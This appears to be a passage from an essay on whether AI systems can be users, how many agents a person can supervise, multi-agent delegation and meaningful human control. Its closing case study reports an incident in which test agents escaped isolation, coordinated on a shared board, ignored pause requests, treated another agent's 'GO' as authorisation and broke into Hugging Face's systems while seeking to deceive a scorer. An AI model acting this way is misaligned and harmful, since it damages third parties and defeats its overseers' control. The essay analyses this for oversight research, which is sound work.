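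He says the same of AI systems. The car's software is driving only because somebody wants to get somewhere. Likewise, when Ana's assistant messages Ben to go to the post office, the message is part of fetching a parcel because Ana wants the parcel.

He considers the objection that a sailor's task also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship, yet sailors are agents. He replies that we can recognise a sailor steering or giving orders as acting intentionally even in isolation, whereas a compass needle means nothing without someone to read it. He groups AI systems with the compass. This is convincing for route planners, but less so for an agent that keeps a written plan. A stranger who found the fountain agent's records could see that it had rejected a photograph because it was two months old and booked someone to take another. Bratton cautions, however, that the reasoning a model displays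 is not a transcript of the processing behind its answer. The records would show that the agent's behaviour, unlike a compass needle's, makes sense without its owner, but they would not prove that the agent had a goal.

The comparison with a severed tentacle is also weakest for an agent without an owner, which is the case that matters most. A severed tentacle feeds nobody and stops moving within hours, while such an agent might continue for years, changing its prices and photographers to keep going. Figà-Talamanca could still deny that the agent generated its goal, but that brings back the objection about borrowed goals.

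### AI as an extension of human purposes

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, regards AI as an extension of human action, rejecting the views that it is just a tool and that it resembles a human subject. A language model learns from texts that people wrote for purposes, and an algorithm is a method for achieving a given purpose. An AI system therefore always needs a purpose from outside. Autonomous people supply that purpose and are ultimately responsible for it. Noller calls intelligence autonomous when it sets its own purpose and heteronomous when it fulfils one it has been given.

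This describes Ana's errand well. The assistant extends what she can do from her kitchen, and its work has a point because she wants her parcel. The account explains less about the fountain agent after the charity closes, because it is unclear whose action the agent then extends. "Humanity's" would be true but unhelpful. Nearly every purpose that a company or a court pursues also began with people, but a photographer could not work out from that whom to ask for her fee.

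### Firms and inner lives

A company can order a parcel, complain about it and send it back, although no single mind in the company wants it. Its goals are borrowed from its founders, owners and customers. If companies can be users, then neither borrowed goals nor the absence of a single mind is enough to exclude AI. But a company has people in it who can understand a complaint and change course, while an AI agent running alone does not. The comparison therefore better supports the claim that people and an AI system can be a user together than the claim that the system can be one alone.

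Bratton replies more generally that people have long tied agency to subjectivity (having a point of view from which one experiences the world) because we experience our own actions as following from our intentions. In his view, AI agents separate the subjectivity that a chatbot performs from its functional agency, which is how it gets things done. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* similarly evaluates agency by function and observable behaviour instead of mental representations. By that standard, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting what it does, across many circumstances, to bring about the same result, as some AI agents clearly do.

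Applying a functional standard still requires identifying which thing has the goal. Bratton describes an agent as a stack of separable layers, including the model, persona, memory and tools, which form an individual only once a session begins. Suppose one session hires a photographer on Monday, and another reads the notes on Tuesday and rejects her picture. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself written instructions. He remains one man because he has one body, but the two sessions may be connected only by a file of notes and an account with money in it. If the notes reliably preserve the goal, the sessions count as one party directing the photographer in the functional sense, but an error in the notes could replace the goal without anyone deciding to.

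The functional standard fits the definition of a user better than a standard based on life or consciousness, because the definition already covers organisations. By the functional standard, an AI can be a user, but few AI systems are. Ana's assistant is not one, since she can call off the errand. The fountain agent is one after the charity has gone, and so is an agent that hires people for a purpose nobody gave it.

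### What depends on the answer

If no AI can be a user, then whenever a person serves an AI, people are using that person through software. On this view, Ben works for Ana, and the photographers work for the charity. The assumption is useful to a worker with a grievance or a journalist with a story, because "the AI decided" is then never a complete answer. In most present cases it also leads them to the right party, since someone opened the account and supplied the money.

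Treating the agent's owner as the user works less well when nobody asked for the errand. Suppose an agent hires a stranger to photograph market stalls while its owner is asleep, for a purpose unrelated to her instructions. Calling her the user would attribute to her a goal she never had. She may still be responsible, because she gave the agent money without setting limits.

Who had control mostly doesn't depend on whether the agent has goals or only behaves as if it did. To find out who could have stopped the photographers, we would check who had the password, who could block the payments and who knew that the agent was running, and the answers would be the same either way. The only open question is whether the agent itself had control, because control means making an outcome follow one's reasons, and it is disputed whether an AI has reasons. For practical purposes, we can ask what information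 would have led it to cancel a booking.

Leibo and colleagues think the same practical approach can settle accountability. They would ask whether it is useful to treat an AI system as having goals, and set aside whether it "truly" has them. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This does not require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or halt its software.

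A simpler rule would require every AI to have a named owner or guardian. An owner holds the system as property and may alter or destroy it. A guardian manages its affairs for its benefit, as people do for a child or for New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. Both arrangements fail when the responsible person has died or cannot be identified, and even a known owner may argue that she could not have foreseen what the system would do.

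Figà-Talamanca objects that holding AI systems accountable is justified only if we have adequate conceptual grounds for treating them as agents, and he thinks we don't. Barandiaran and Almendros also refuse to let social convention decide what these systems are. Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the aims of accountability. Compensation requires only assets that a court can reach, but deterrence also requires that the threat of seizure change conduct. A ship's owner has a reason to come forward and save the ship, but nobody will come forward for an ownerless agent, so the threat changes its conduct only if the agent itself responds to threats. Researchers could test for that response without a theory of agency.

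Asking a party to answer for what it did is different, because this is fair only if the party can understand the complaint and change its behavior in response. Whether an AI can do that in more than a functional sense is still disputed, and seizing its bank balance would not settle the dispute. But if the people who closed the charity and left the agent running can be found, they can be asked to explain themselves now.

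## One person with many AIs, and one AI with many people

The agent that mapped a city's drinking fountains worked in separate sessions, but while it served a single charity, it mattered little whether we counted it as one AI or several. The count matters more when one person directs fifty AIs or a thousand people share one, because it affects how much there is to supervise and how far a single mistake can spread.

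### What counts as one AI

A model is the trained program, a very large set of numbers that a company can copy onto many machines. Each instance of the model has its own context and task. A persona is the character an instance presents to its user, including its name and manner. The surrounding software, often called a harness, runs the model in a loop, stores its notes, and holds its tools and permissions, such as access to a bank account. As Bratton points out, the user sees all these layers as one coherent character.

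Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. A bank and an airline can give the same model different names and manners, so a customer who compares their answers may think she has asked two AIs when she has asked one model twice. A company can also replace the model behind a persona but keep the persona's name and its memory of the customer. "One AI" could therefore mean any of the following.

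| One... | What stays the same | What the count helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained numbers | How many people a single flaw can reach |
| Instance | The context and the task | How much work there is to supervise |
| Persona | The name and manner | How many parties a user thinks she is dealing with |
| Installation of the surrounding software | The memory, tools and permissions | How much someone can do with one stolen password, or stop with one switch |

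A fleet of robotaxis that all run the same driving software is one AI if we count the software and thousands if we count the running instances. The number of instances can also change during a task. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, name each arrangement by the number of people and then the number of AI systems, so "single/multi" means one person with several systems and "multi/single" means several people with one system. They count a company as one person if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one, and they leave open when that is true. They expect arrangements of one person and one powerful system to be short-lived, because the owner can sell copies, competitors can build their own,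 outsiders will want a say in how the system is used, and the people who built it may disagree about what to do with it.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor needs to count instances, since any of them may need her attention. Fan-out is the number she can supervise before some of them have to wait. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time, I, is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. One cycle lasts N + I minutes and takes I minutes of her time, so each robot uses a fraction I/(N + I) of her attention. Dividing her whole attention by that fraction gives

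fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

The same formula applies to software agents. If each agent works for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle at most 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. While the first agent works, she spends 3 minutes on each of the other four and returns to the first just as it stops. If each agent needs 6 minutes of attention, she has time for only two others, and the limit is 12/6 + 1 = 3.

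The formula assumes that the agents are alike and independent, that both times are constant, that the agents need help in a regular rotation, that the supervisor switches between them instantly, and that there is enough work for all of them. With more realistic timing, five agents are too many. Suppose both times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that simple queueing models use. Each of the five agents then waits almost 4 minutes on average whenever it needs help, even though the supervisor is idle for a fifth of the time.

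People also perform badly when they have no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the first example takes up 20% of the supervisor's time, so by this standard she should supervise three.

A high fan-out does not always mean the agents are good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to run into trouble. The formula then gives a higher number of robots per person, although together they may get no more done.

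### What the robot experiments found

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots that had to find ten targets in a maze. They gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving at a time. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second kind bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a route around nearby obstacles. At an obstacle density of 35%, participants kept an average of 1.5, 2.9 and 5.1 robots of each kind moving, respectively. At 22%, they kept an average of 9.1 of the planning robots moving.

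The researchers could not time the thinking behind each command, so they divided the time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. This figure should have been about the same for all three kinds of robot, since they had the same controls, and it was. But when a smaller screen forced participants to scroll, the figure for the simplest robots no longer matched the others, perhaps because participants were then giving commands almost continuously to a single robot.

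An earlier attempt to use neglect time had failed. Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could run on their own, but participants often stepped in sooner because they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably step in even sooner with real ones. A later paper, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

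Cummings and Mitchell studied people who each supervised four simulated military aircraft. They added waiting time, W, to the formula, which became N/(I + W) + 1. In the example with 12 minutes of unattended work (N) and 3 of attention (I), 3 minutes of waiting lowered the limit from 5 to 3. In their simulation, including waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed help. Even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the predicted capacity fell by 36%.

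This finding is especially relevant to language-model agents. An agent that stops and asks for help joins a queue that its supervisor can see. But if an agent misunderstands its task and carries on confidently, nothing on the supervisor's screen shows that its neglect time has already run out.

The formula also fails when agents affect one another. In a swarm, each robot reacts to its neighbours, so an operator who sends a second command before the group has settled can split it. It may be better to wait. Several AI instances editing the same document could pose a similar problem, since correcting one may disrupt the others.

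### Reviewing what AI writes

Much of the work of supervising software agents is reading what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

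The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by having AI programs do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with... | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
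| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of pull requests she approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow careful reading, and the records do not show how often it did. But reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention, and most of the extra work was approved without it.

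This exposes a weakness in fan-out as a target. If a supervisor cuts her attention from 3 minutes per agent to 1, the formula raises her limit from 5 agents to 13. Interaction time is supposed to be the time needed to restore acceptable work, but a company that measures only how long she spends on each approval cannot tell whether she has become more capable or just stopped reading.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or human reviewers may not have been catching many serious faults before. Some problems may also take longer to appear, and these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI,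 with unlimited spending on the tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat its gain in output as an upper bound. They did not count how many agents each developer ran at once, so fan-out for programmers cannot be estimated from the study.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found some evidence of the same pattern in public code projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI cannot account for the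 whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Newcomers' changes probably need more checking, since newcomers know less about what a change might break.

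### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Robotaxi companies employ people to help their cars remotely. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, but the fleet includes cars that are not driving, so the fan-out is not 43.

Waymo's weekly totals are more informative. With seventy assistants on duty at any time, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. That averages less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride, which is possible only if most rides need little or no help.

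Waymo's remote assistants do not drive its robotaxis. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo described their role as advice and support, and said that only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. When an assistant tells a car whether a lane is closed, she lends it her judgement, but the car's software still chooses what to do. She is then closer to a prosthesis than to a user, so the ratio of people to cars does not show how many people are in charge.

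How much control the assistants have depends on whether a car can reject their advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that US senator Ed Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". All seven companies that answered his inquiry claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a car follows bad advice, the assistant has more influence over it than an adviser would.

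Sharing a pool of assistants works well when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, because they usually need help at different times. It would work much less well if a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and hundreds of cars needed help at once.

### Several principals, one AI

Most people who share a model never come into conflict over it. Two users can give it opposite instructions at the same moment, but each user's instructions go to a separate instance. Conflicts arise when people share an instance, its memory or its permissions.

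Suppose three siblings share an AI assistant that manages their late mother's house. They can sell the house, rent it out or keep it empty for family visits. Clear rules for settling disagreements are easy to write, but each gives someone an advantage. If the assistant follows the latest instruction, the most persistent sibling gets their way. If the eldest has the final say, the other two can only advise. If all three must agree, anyone who is happy with the current arrangement can block a change.

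Majority voting seems fairer, but it can leave the assistant without an answer. Imagine that the siblings rank the options like this:

| Sibling | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Sell | Let | Keep |
| Jonas | Let | Keep | Sell |
| Elif | Keep | Sell | Let |

Two of the three siblings prefer selling the house to letting it, two prefer letting to keeping, and two prefer keeping to selling. If the assistant first asks them to choose between selling and letting, selling wins but then loses to keeping. If it starts with letting and keeping, letting wins but then loses to selling. If it starts with keeping and selling, keeping wins but then loses to letting. Although the siblings cast every vote, the order of the questions determines the result, so whoever sets that order, possibly a programmer who never thought about it, has more control than any of them.

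Better software cannot remove this problem, because the siblings have no joint preference to discover. An assistant can still tell them that their preferences form a cycle, which might start a useful conversation. It should also ask them to agree on a procedure before it knows how they would vote, since afterwards each will favour the procedure that suits her.

Critch and Krueger distinguish instructing a system from controlling it, which includes being able to shut it down when instructions no longer work. The siblings could use different rules for the two. Any one of them might be able to stop a payment, while two would have to agree to start one. This makes the assistant slower, but a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken sale. The rule would be worse when stopping is dangerous, such as in managing a patient's medicine.

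Shared memory causes a different kind of conflict. If Jonas tells the assistant that he needs money urgently, and Maria later asks it what price he would accept for his share of the house, it cannot be loyal to both. Separate instances would help only if they also kept separate notes. Bratton expects agents with several users to need interfaces designed for groups, which would also share out credit and accountability. The siblings' interface would at least have to show who gave each instruction and what each sibling can read.

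### Errors that many users share

When many people rely on one model, their errors may no longer be independent. Suppose 1,000 people each ask their own instance one question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the errors are independent.

The spread around that average depends on how much the errors are shared. If the errors are independent, the variance is np(1 − p) = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 3. Most days have between 7 and 13 wrong answers, and a day with more than 30 almost never happens. If the errors are fully shared, all 1,000 answers are right 99% of the time and all are wrong the other 1%. The variance is then n²p(1 − p) = 9,900, and the standard deviation is about 99.

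Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If every pair of users has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the variance is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is already about 32, ten times the figure for independent errors, so even a weak correlation matters a great deal when there are many users. This calculation assumes a value for ρ, and the actual correlation between a given model's errors has to be measured. Instances differ in their context and in the random choices they make when producing text, which lowers the correlation, while identical instructions or a shared source of information raise it. For example, if a delivery company changes the layout of its emails, a thousand assistants might copy the wrong tracking number on the same morning.

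Shared errors are harder to handle than independent ones because they can arrive all at once. A post office that can sort out 20 mistaken pickups a day would be overwhelmed by 1,000. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because a user who checks her answer with a neighbour or a second instance may get the same wrong answer and become more confident in it. If two instances each miss 1% of mistakes, independently of each other, about 1 mistake in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss exactly the same mistakes, the second check catches nothing more and the rate stays at 1 in 100. When AI programs review AI-written code, it therefore matters whether the writer and the reviewer use the same model, and giving one model two personas does not protect against shared errors.

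Sharing a model also has an advantage, because once someone finds a common error, the developer can correct it for everyone, whereas independent errors have to be found one by one. The case for using several different models is strongest where a single failure would do irreversible damage.

### From moving a limb to reading summaries

Someone who moves a robotic arm sees it respond at once and can correct it before it reaches the wrong cup. A person who divides her attention equally among fifty agents has 1.2 minutes an hour for each. She cannot follow their actions as they happen, so she has to rely on reports of what they have done.

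Her work then resembles a manager's. She sets goals and budgets, decides which actions need her approval, and reads summaries. Bratton suggests that human work may shift towards setting values, overseeing machines and making long-term judgements, and that people will direct groups of agents through diagrams more than through conversation. Directing agents could give a person more influence over the result than doing each step herself, but it also makes her depend on whoever or whatever prepares the summaries. If an agent reports that it has "contacted all suppliers", she may not find out what it wrote in her name until a supplier sends an angry reply.

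She can check some of the work at random. If one of her fifty agents has gone wrong and she inspects five, she has a 10% chance of finding it. With ten faulty agents, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%. If all fifty have the same fault, she is certain to see it, though she still has to recognise it. Random checks are therefore much better at finding common faults than rare ones. To guard against rare but serious mistakes, she needs limits that apply to every agent, such as a cap on what each can spend without asking her.

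The comparison with a manager also has a limit. One of fifty employees may object to an instruction that the others accept, because their training and experience differ. Fifty instances of one model are more likely to misunderstand the instruction in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it was clear.

A person who shares a model with many others is even less like the wearer of an artificial arm. She can correct her own instance, and its notes may adapt to her as an arm adapts to its wearer, but she has no say over the model. When the developer replaces it, instructions she has refined for months may stop working, and thousands of other people may have the same problem that day.

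## Control among many people and many AIs

The siblings Maria, Jonas and Elif share an AI assistant for their late mother's house, and each might also have their own. Maria's assistant could ask the house assistant what the house would sell for, and Jonas's could ask Maria's whether she would settle for renting it out, without any of the siblings taking part. No single person or AI would then direct the whole group of three people and four AIs.

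### The four delegation structures

Critch and Krueger treat all such arrangements as delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems, and their labels give the number of people first and the number of AI systems second. Treating the arrangements as delegation makes it possible to compare them without deciding whether an AI has a point of view. In their account, successful delegation requires people to understand what a system will do (comprehension), instruct it and control it.

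| Structure | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | Elif asks her assistant to find a roofer | One person has to understand, instruct and be able to stop one system |
| Single/multi | Elif has one agent find a roofer and another look for cheaper insurance | The agents can affect each other |
| Multi/single | The siblings share the house assistant | People have to agree on instructions and on who may stop the system |
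| Multi/multi | The siblings use the house assistant and three assistants of their own | A system can receive instructions that started with someone it has no contact with |

Elif's agents can each do their job well and still cause trouble together. Suppose one books a roofer for the first free week, while the other switches the house to a cheaper insurance policy that excludes building work. She could see the problem only by looking at both actions. Adding people creates a different problem because they may want different things. When the siblings voted on selling, letting or keeping the house, for example, each option lost to another.

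These difficulties combine when there are several people and several AIs. Maria and Jonas can each switch off their own assistant, but neither can necessarily undo what the two assistants have already arranged. Critch and Krueger give the internet as an example of a machine that has no owner and is hard to shut down.

They also consider whether it would be enough to solve the single/single case and leave the rest to ordinary cooperation. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' automated trading systems helped cause a sudden fall in the stock market. AI agents that deal with one another directly are more likely to leave people with a single afternoon to respond, as the traders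 had, than with the years that governments had to negotiate.

### The arrangement as a graph

In a graph, each party is a point and each possible connection between two parties is a line. Each of n parties can connect to n − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 lines. The siblings and all their assistants make seven parties, which gives 7 × 6/2 = 21 lines, while Elif and a single assistant have one.

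| Arrangement | Person–person | Person–AI | AI–AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One person, four AIs | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Three people, one AI | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Three people, four AIs | 3 | 12 | 6 | 21 |

When one person uses four AIs, four of the ten possible links include the person and six are between AIs. The number of possible links grows faster than the group. Doubling a group of three people and four AIs to six people and eight AIs raises it from 7 × 6/2 = 21 to 14 × 13/2 = 91.

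These are possible links, and the siblings could close most of them, for instance by letting each assistant write only to its owner and to the house assistant. If they leave every link open, an instruction from Maria can reach the house assistant directly or through any number of the other five parties, in any order. There are 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326 routes that don't pass through anyone twice. Someone who wants to know why the house assistant did something may have to find out which route the instruction took.

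A shared noticeboard makes the graph simpler but harder to supervise. Seven lines to the board replace the 21 needed to connect every pair of parties directly, since each party can read what the others post. Removing the board would cut every connection at once, but a supervisor has to know the board exists to remove it.

### How an instruction changes along a chain

Delegation is nested when a party that receives a task passes some of it on. Suppose Jonas tells his assistant to get the house ready for tenants by June, but to leave their mother's study alone until Elif has been through the papers. His assistant asks the house assistant to have every room ready by 1 June and to do the study last. The house assistant hires a clearance firm, whose booking agent tells the crew to empty the house by 31 May, ending with the study. The crew follows its instructions, and the papers are gone before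 Elif gets there.

Each message fairly summarized the one before, but a condition had turned into a place in the schedule. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a given condition, independently of the others, the condition has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of surviving four handovers and about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A date or a price probably lasts longer, while a reason that nobody wrote down is lost at the first handover.

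An instruction can also gain authority as it is passed along. Jonas's wish to have the house ready by June reached the crew as an order from the owners, although his sisters had never agreed to it. Forwarding his exact words would have preserved the condition about the study, but the crew still would not have known whether he was entitled to give the order. A limit on the act itself, such as requiring two siblings to agree to any payment, works better here because it applies however forcefully the request is worded when it arrives.

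### Institutions with defined roles

Evans and colleagues expect each of us to move in and out of many groups of people and AIs every day. Elif might direct three of her own agents at breakfast, answer a question from her employer's AI an hour later and join her siblings in the evening. If they are right, aligning an AI (getting it to act as people want) must involve more than that AI and one person or company.

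Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant alignment method, trains a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents work within lasting structures of roles and norms, as people do in courts and markets. A court can function with a new judge because everyone knows what a judge may do. Evans and colleagues also want institutions to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for unfair effects on some groups.

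Bratton, who co-wrote that essay, adds in *Agentworld* that a person, a group, an agent or a mixture of them should be able to fill a role. The siblings could have one role for proposing work on the house, another for approving the cost and a third for raising objections. Maria might approve costs this year and Jonas next year, while an AI raises objections throughout. Whoever takes over a role would need to learn its rules, but not the whole history of the house.

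The evidence for this proposal is thin. Evans and colleagues cite their own finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, imitate a debate among several points of view, and that this explains their greater accuracy on hard problems. The finding supports building disagreement into AI systems, but it does not show that roles would keep separate agents working toward the goals of the people they serve. The comparison with courts is also incomplete, because a judge who ignores the rules can lose her post and her reputation, and it is unclear what would give an AI agent a comparable reason to stay within its role.

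The group interfaces that Bratton expects would also let people plan together and act in a set order. The siblings might share a diagram that shows the clearance job as a box with Jonas's name, connected by a line to a second box marked "study: waiting for Elif". That would probably have saved the papers if the assistants had to update the diagram and somebody looked at it. *Agentworld* is a call for papers and includes no trial of such an interface.

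### Whether anyone understands the whole

Roles can work smoothly even when no one who fills them understands the result. Evans and colleagues mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without grasping what they did for the wider economy. They count this as an achievement because the system was more intelligent than he was. For control, it is a weakness, because the scribe could have gone on filling in his tablets correctly even if the way the accounts were used had begun to starve a city.

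Bratton concedes that agents may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to meaningfully oversee individual outputs. He suggests adding institutions that oversee other institutions. This may help, but someone still has to notice when the overseers are wrong.

Theorists of organisations have disagreed about this problem for decades. Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's 1984 work on "normal accidents", which implies that we should expect catastrophic failures by default if AI turns the world into one complex and tightly coupled system. They also cite research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident. It is unknown whether the second finding would hold for groups that form and dissolve several times a day.

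It would be reasonable to require that, for any outcome that matters, some person understands enough of what led to it and could have changed it. Understanding everything is too much to ask. No judge understands the whole legal system, yet an appeal court can find out how a single judgment came about and overturn it.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave this kind of requirement a more exact form in 2018. "Meaningful human control" was by then a common phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons, where people who agreed that humans should keep it did not agree on what it was. Their account has two conditions:

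- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to watch every step. If the house assistant postpones the roof repairs because of a storm warning, it tracks the siblings' concern for the roofers even while all three siblings are asleep. A person who approves every step may still not satisfy the tracing condition if she doesn't understand what she is approving.

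When Elif directs one assistant, we can test tracking by changing something that matters to her, such as the weather, and seeing whether the assistant changes its plans. Tracing leads to Elif if she knows that the assistant can book and pay for work. If she thinks it only makes suggestions, we would have to look for someone at the company that built it who understands what it can do.

Several agents can each pass the tracking test but fail it as a group, as the roofing and insurance agents did, so the test has to cover what they do together. Elif is still the obvious person to trace their actions to, but it is less certain that she understands them, particularly as the number of agents approaches her fan-out.

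An assistant that serves all three siblings cannot track their reasons where they conflict. It can track the reasons they share, such as not wanting a roofer to fall, and for the rest it can follow a procedure they have all accepted. Tracing requires only one sibling to understand the assistant, but each may assume that one of the others does.

The clearance of the study fails both tests. Elif's reason for keeping the papers made no difference to what the crew did. Jonas knew what he had asked for, and the manager of the clearance firm knew what jobs her booking agent accepted, but nobody understood the steps in between. The siblings could put one person in charge of each type of handover between assistants, or forbid handovers that no person has read. Either rule would take away some of the convenience they got the assistants for.

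### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended them to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead left messages for one another on a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

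OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

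OpenAI's plan included no links between these agents, but 1,200 of them were each linked to a single board, which made 1,200 × 1,199/2 = 719,400 pairings possible.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They could already produce the answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check the method, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

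#### How the agents coordinated

The board that the attackers used began with one agent's request for help. About ten hours later, that agent gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This coordinator organised hundreds of agents into projects, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that began with the coordinator. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

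The instructions changed along these chains much as Jonas's did, but further. OpenAI had told each agent to use one specified flaw in one program. By 11 July, hundreds of them were working on assignments to get deeper into another company's servers. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover unauthorised harm to real systems. When another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had given any.

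The agents also built something like the institutions that Evans and colleagues recommend. They had coordinators, specialists and agreed words for holding, vetoing and stopping an action, and new coordinators emerged for the attack on Hugging Face when the earlier one played only a small part in it. The roles sometimes restrained them. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, another rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. But agents also ignored requests to pause, and on the whole the roles made the group better at pursuing an aim that nobody at OpenAI had given it. Evans and colleagues could rightly reply that no outside institution checked the board. The incident therefore counts against relying on roles alone, and perhaps supports their proposal that institutions with different values should audit one another.

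#### What people knew

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates on which its staff learned something or took a decision.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to an alert connected it with a test in which agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
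| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level access to the shared service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, having rebuilt the service and so erased the old board |
| 17 July | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible and told Hugging Face |

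The main attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and by OpenAI's account, the company did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended. The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

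#### Both tests applied

This case does not clearly fit one of the four structures. OpenAI had planned many separate single/single delegations. Once the agents were in contact, the arrangement looked like single/multi, with the company as the single party. But the company was hardly organised well enough to count as one party by Critch and Krueger's standard, because its teams did not combine what their staff knew. In practice, the arrangement was closer to multi/multi.

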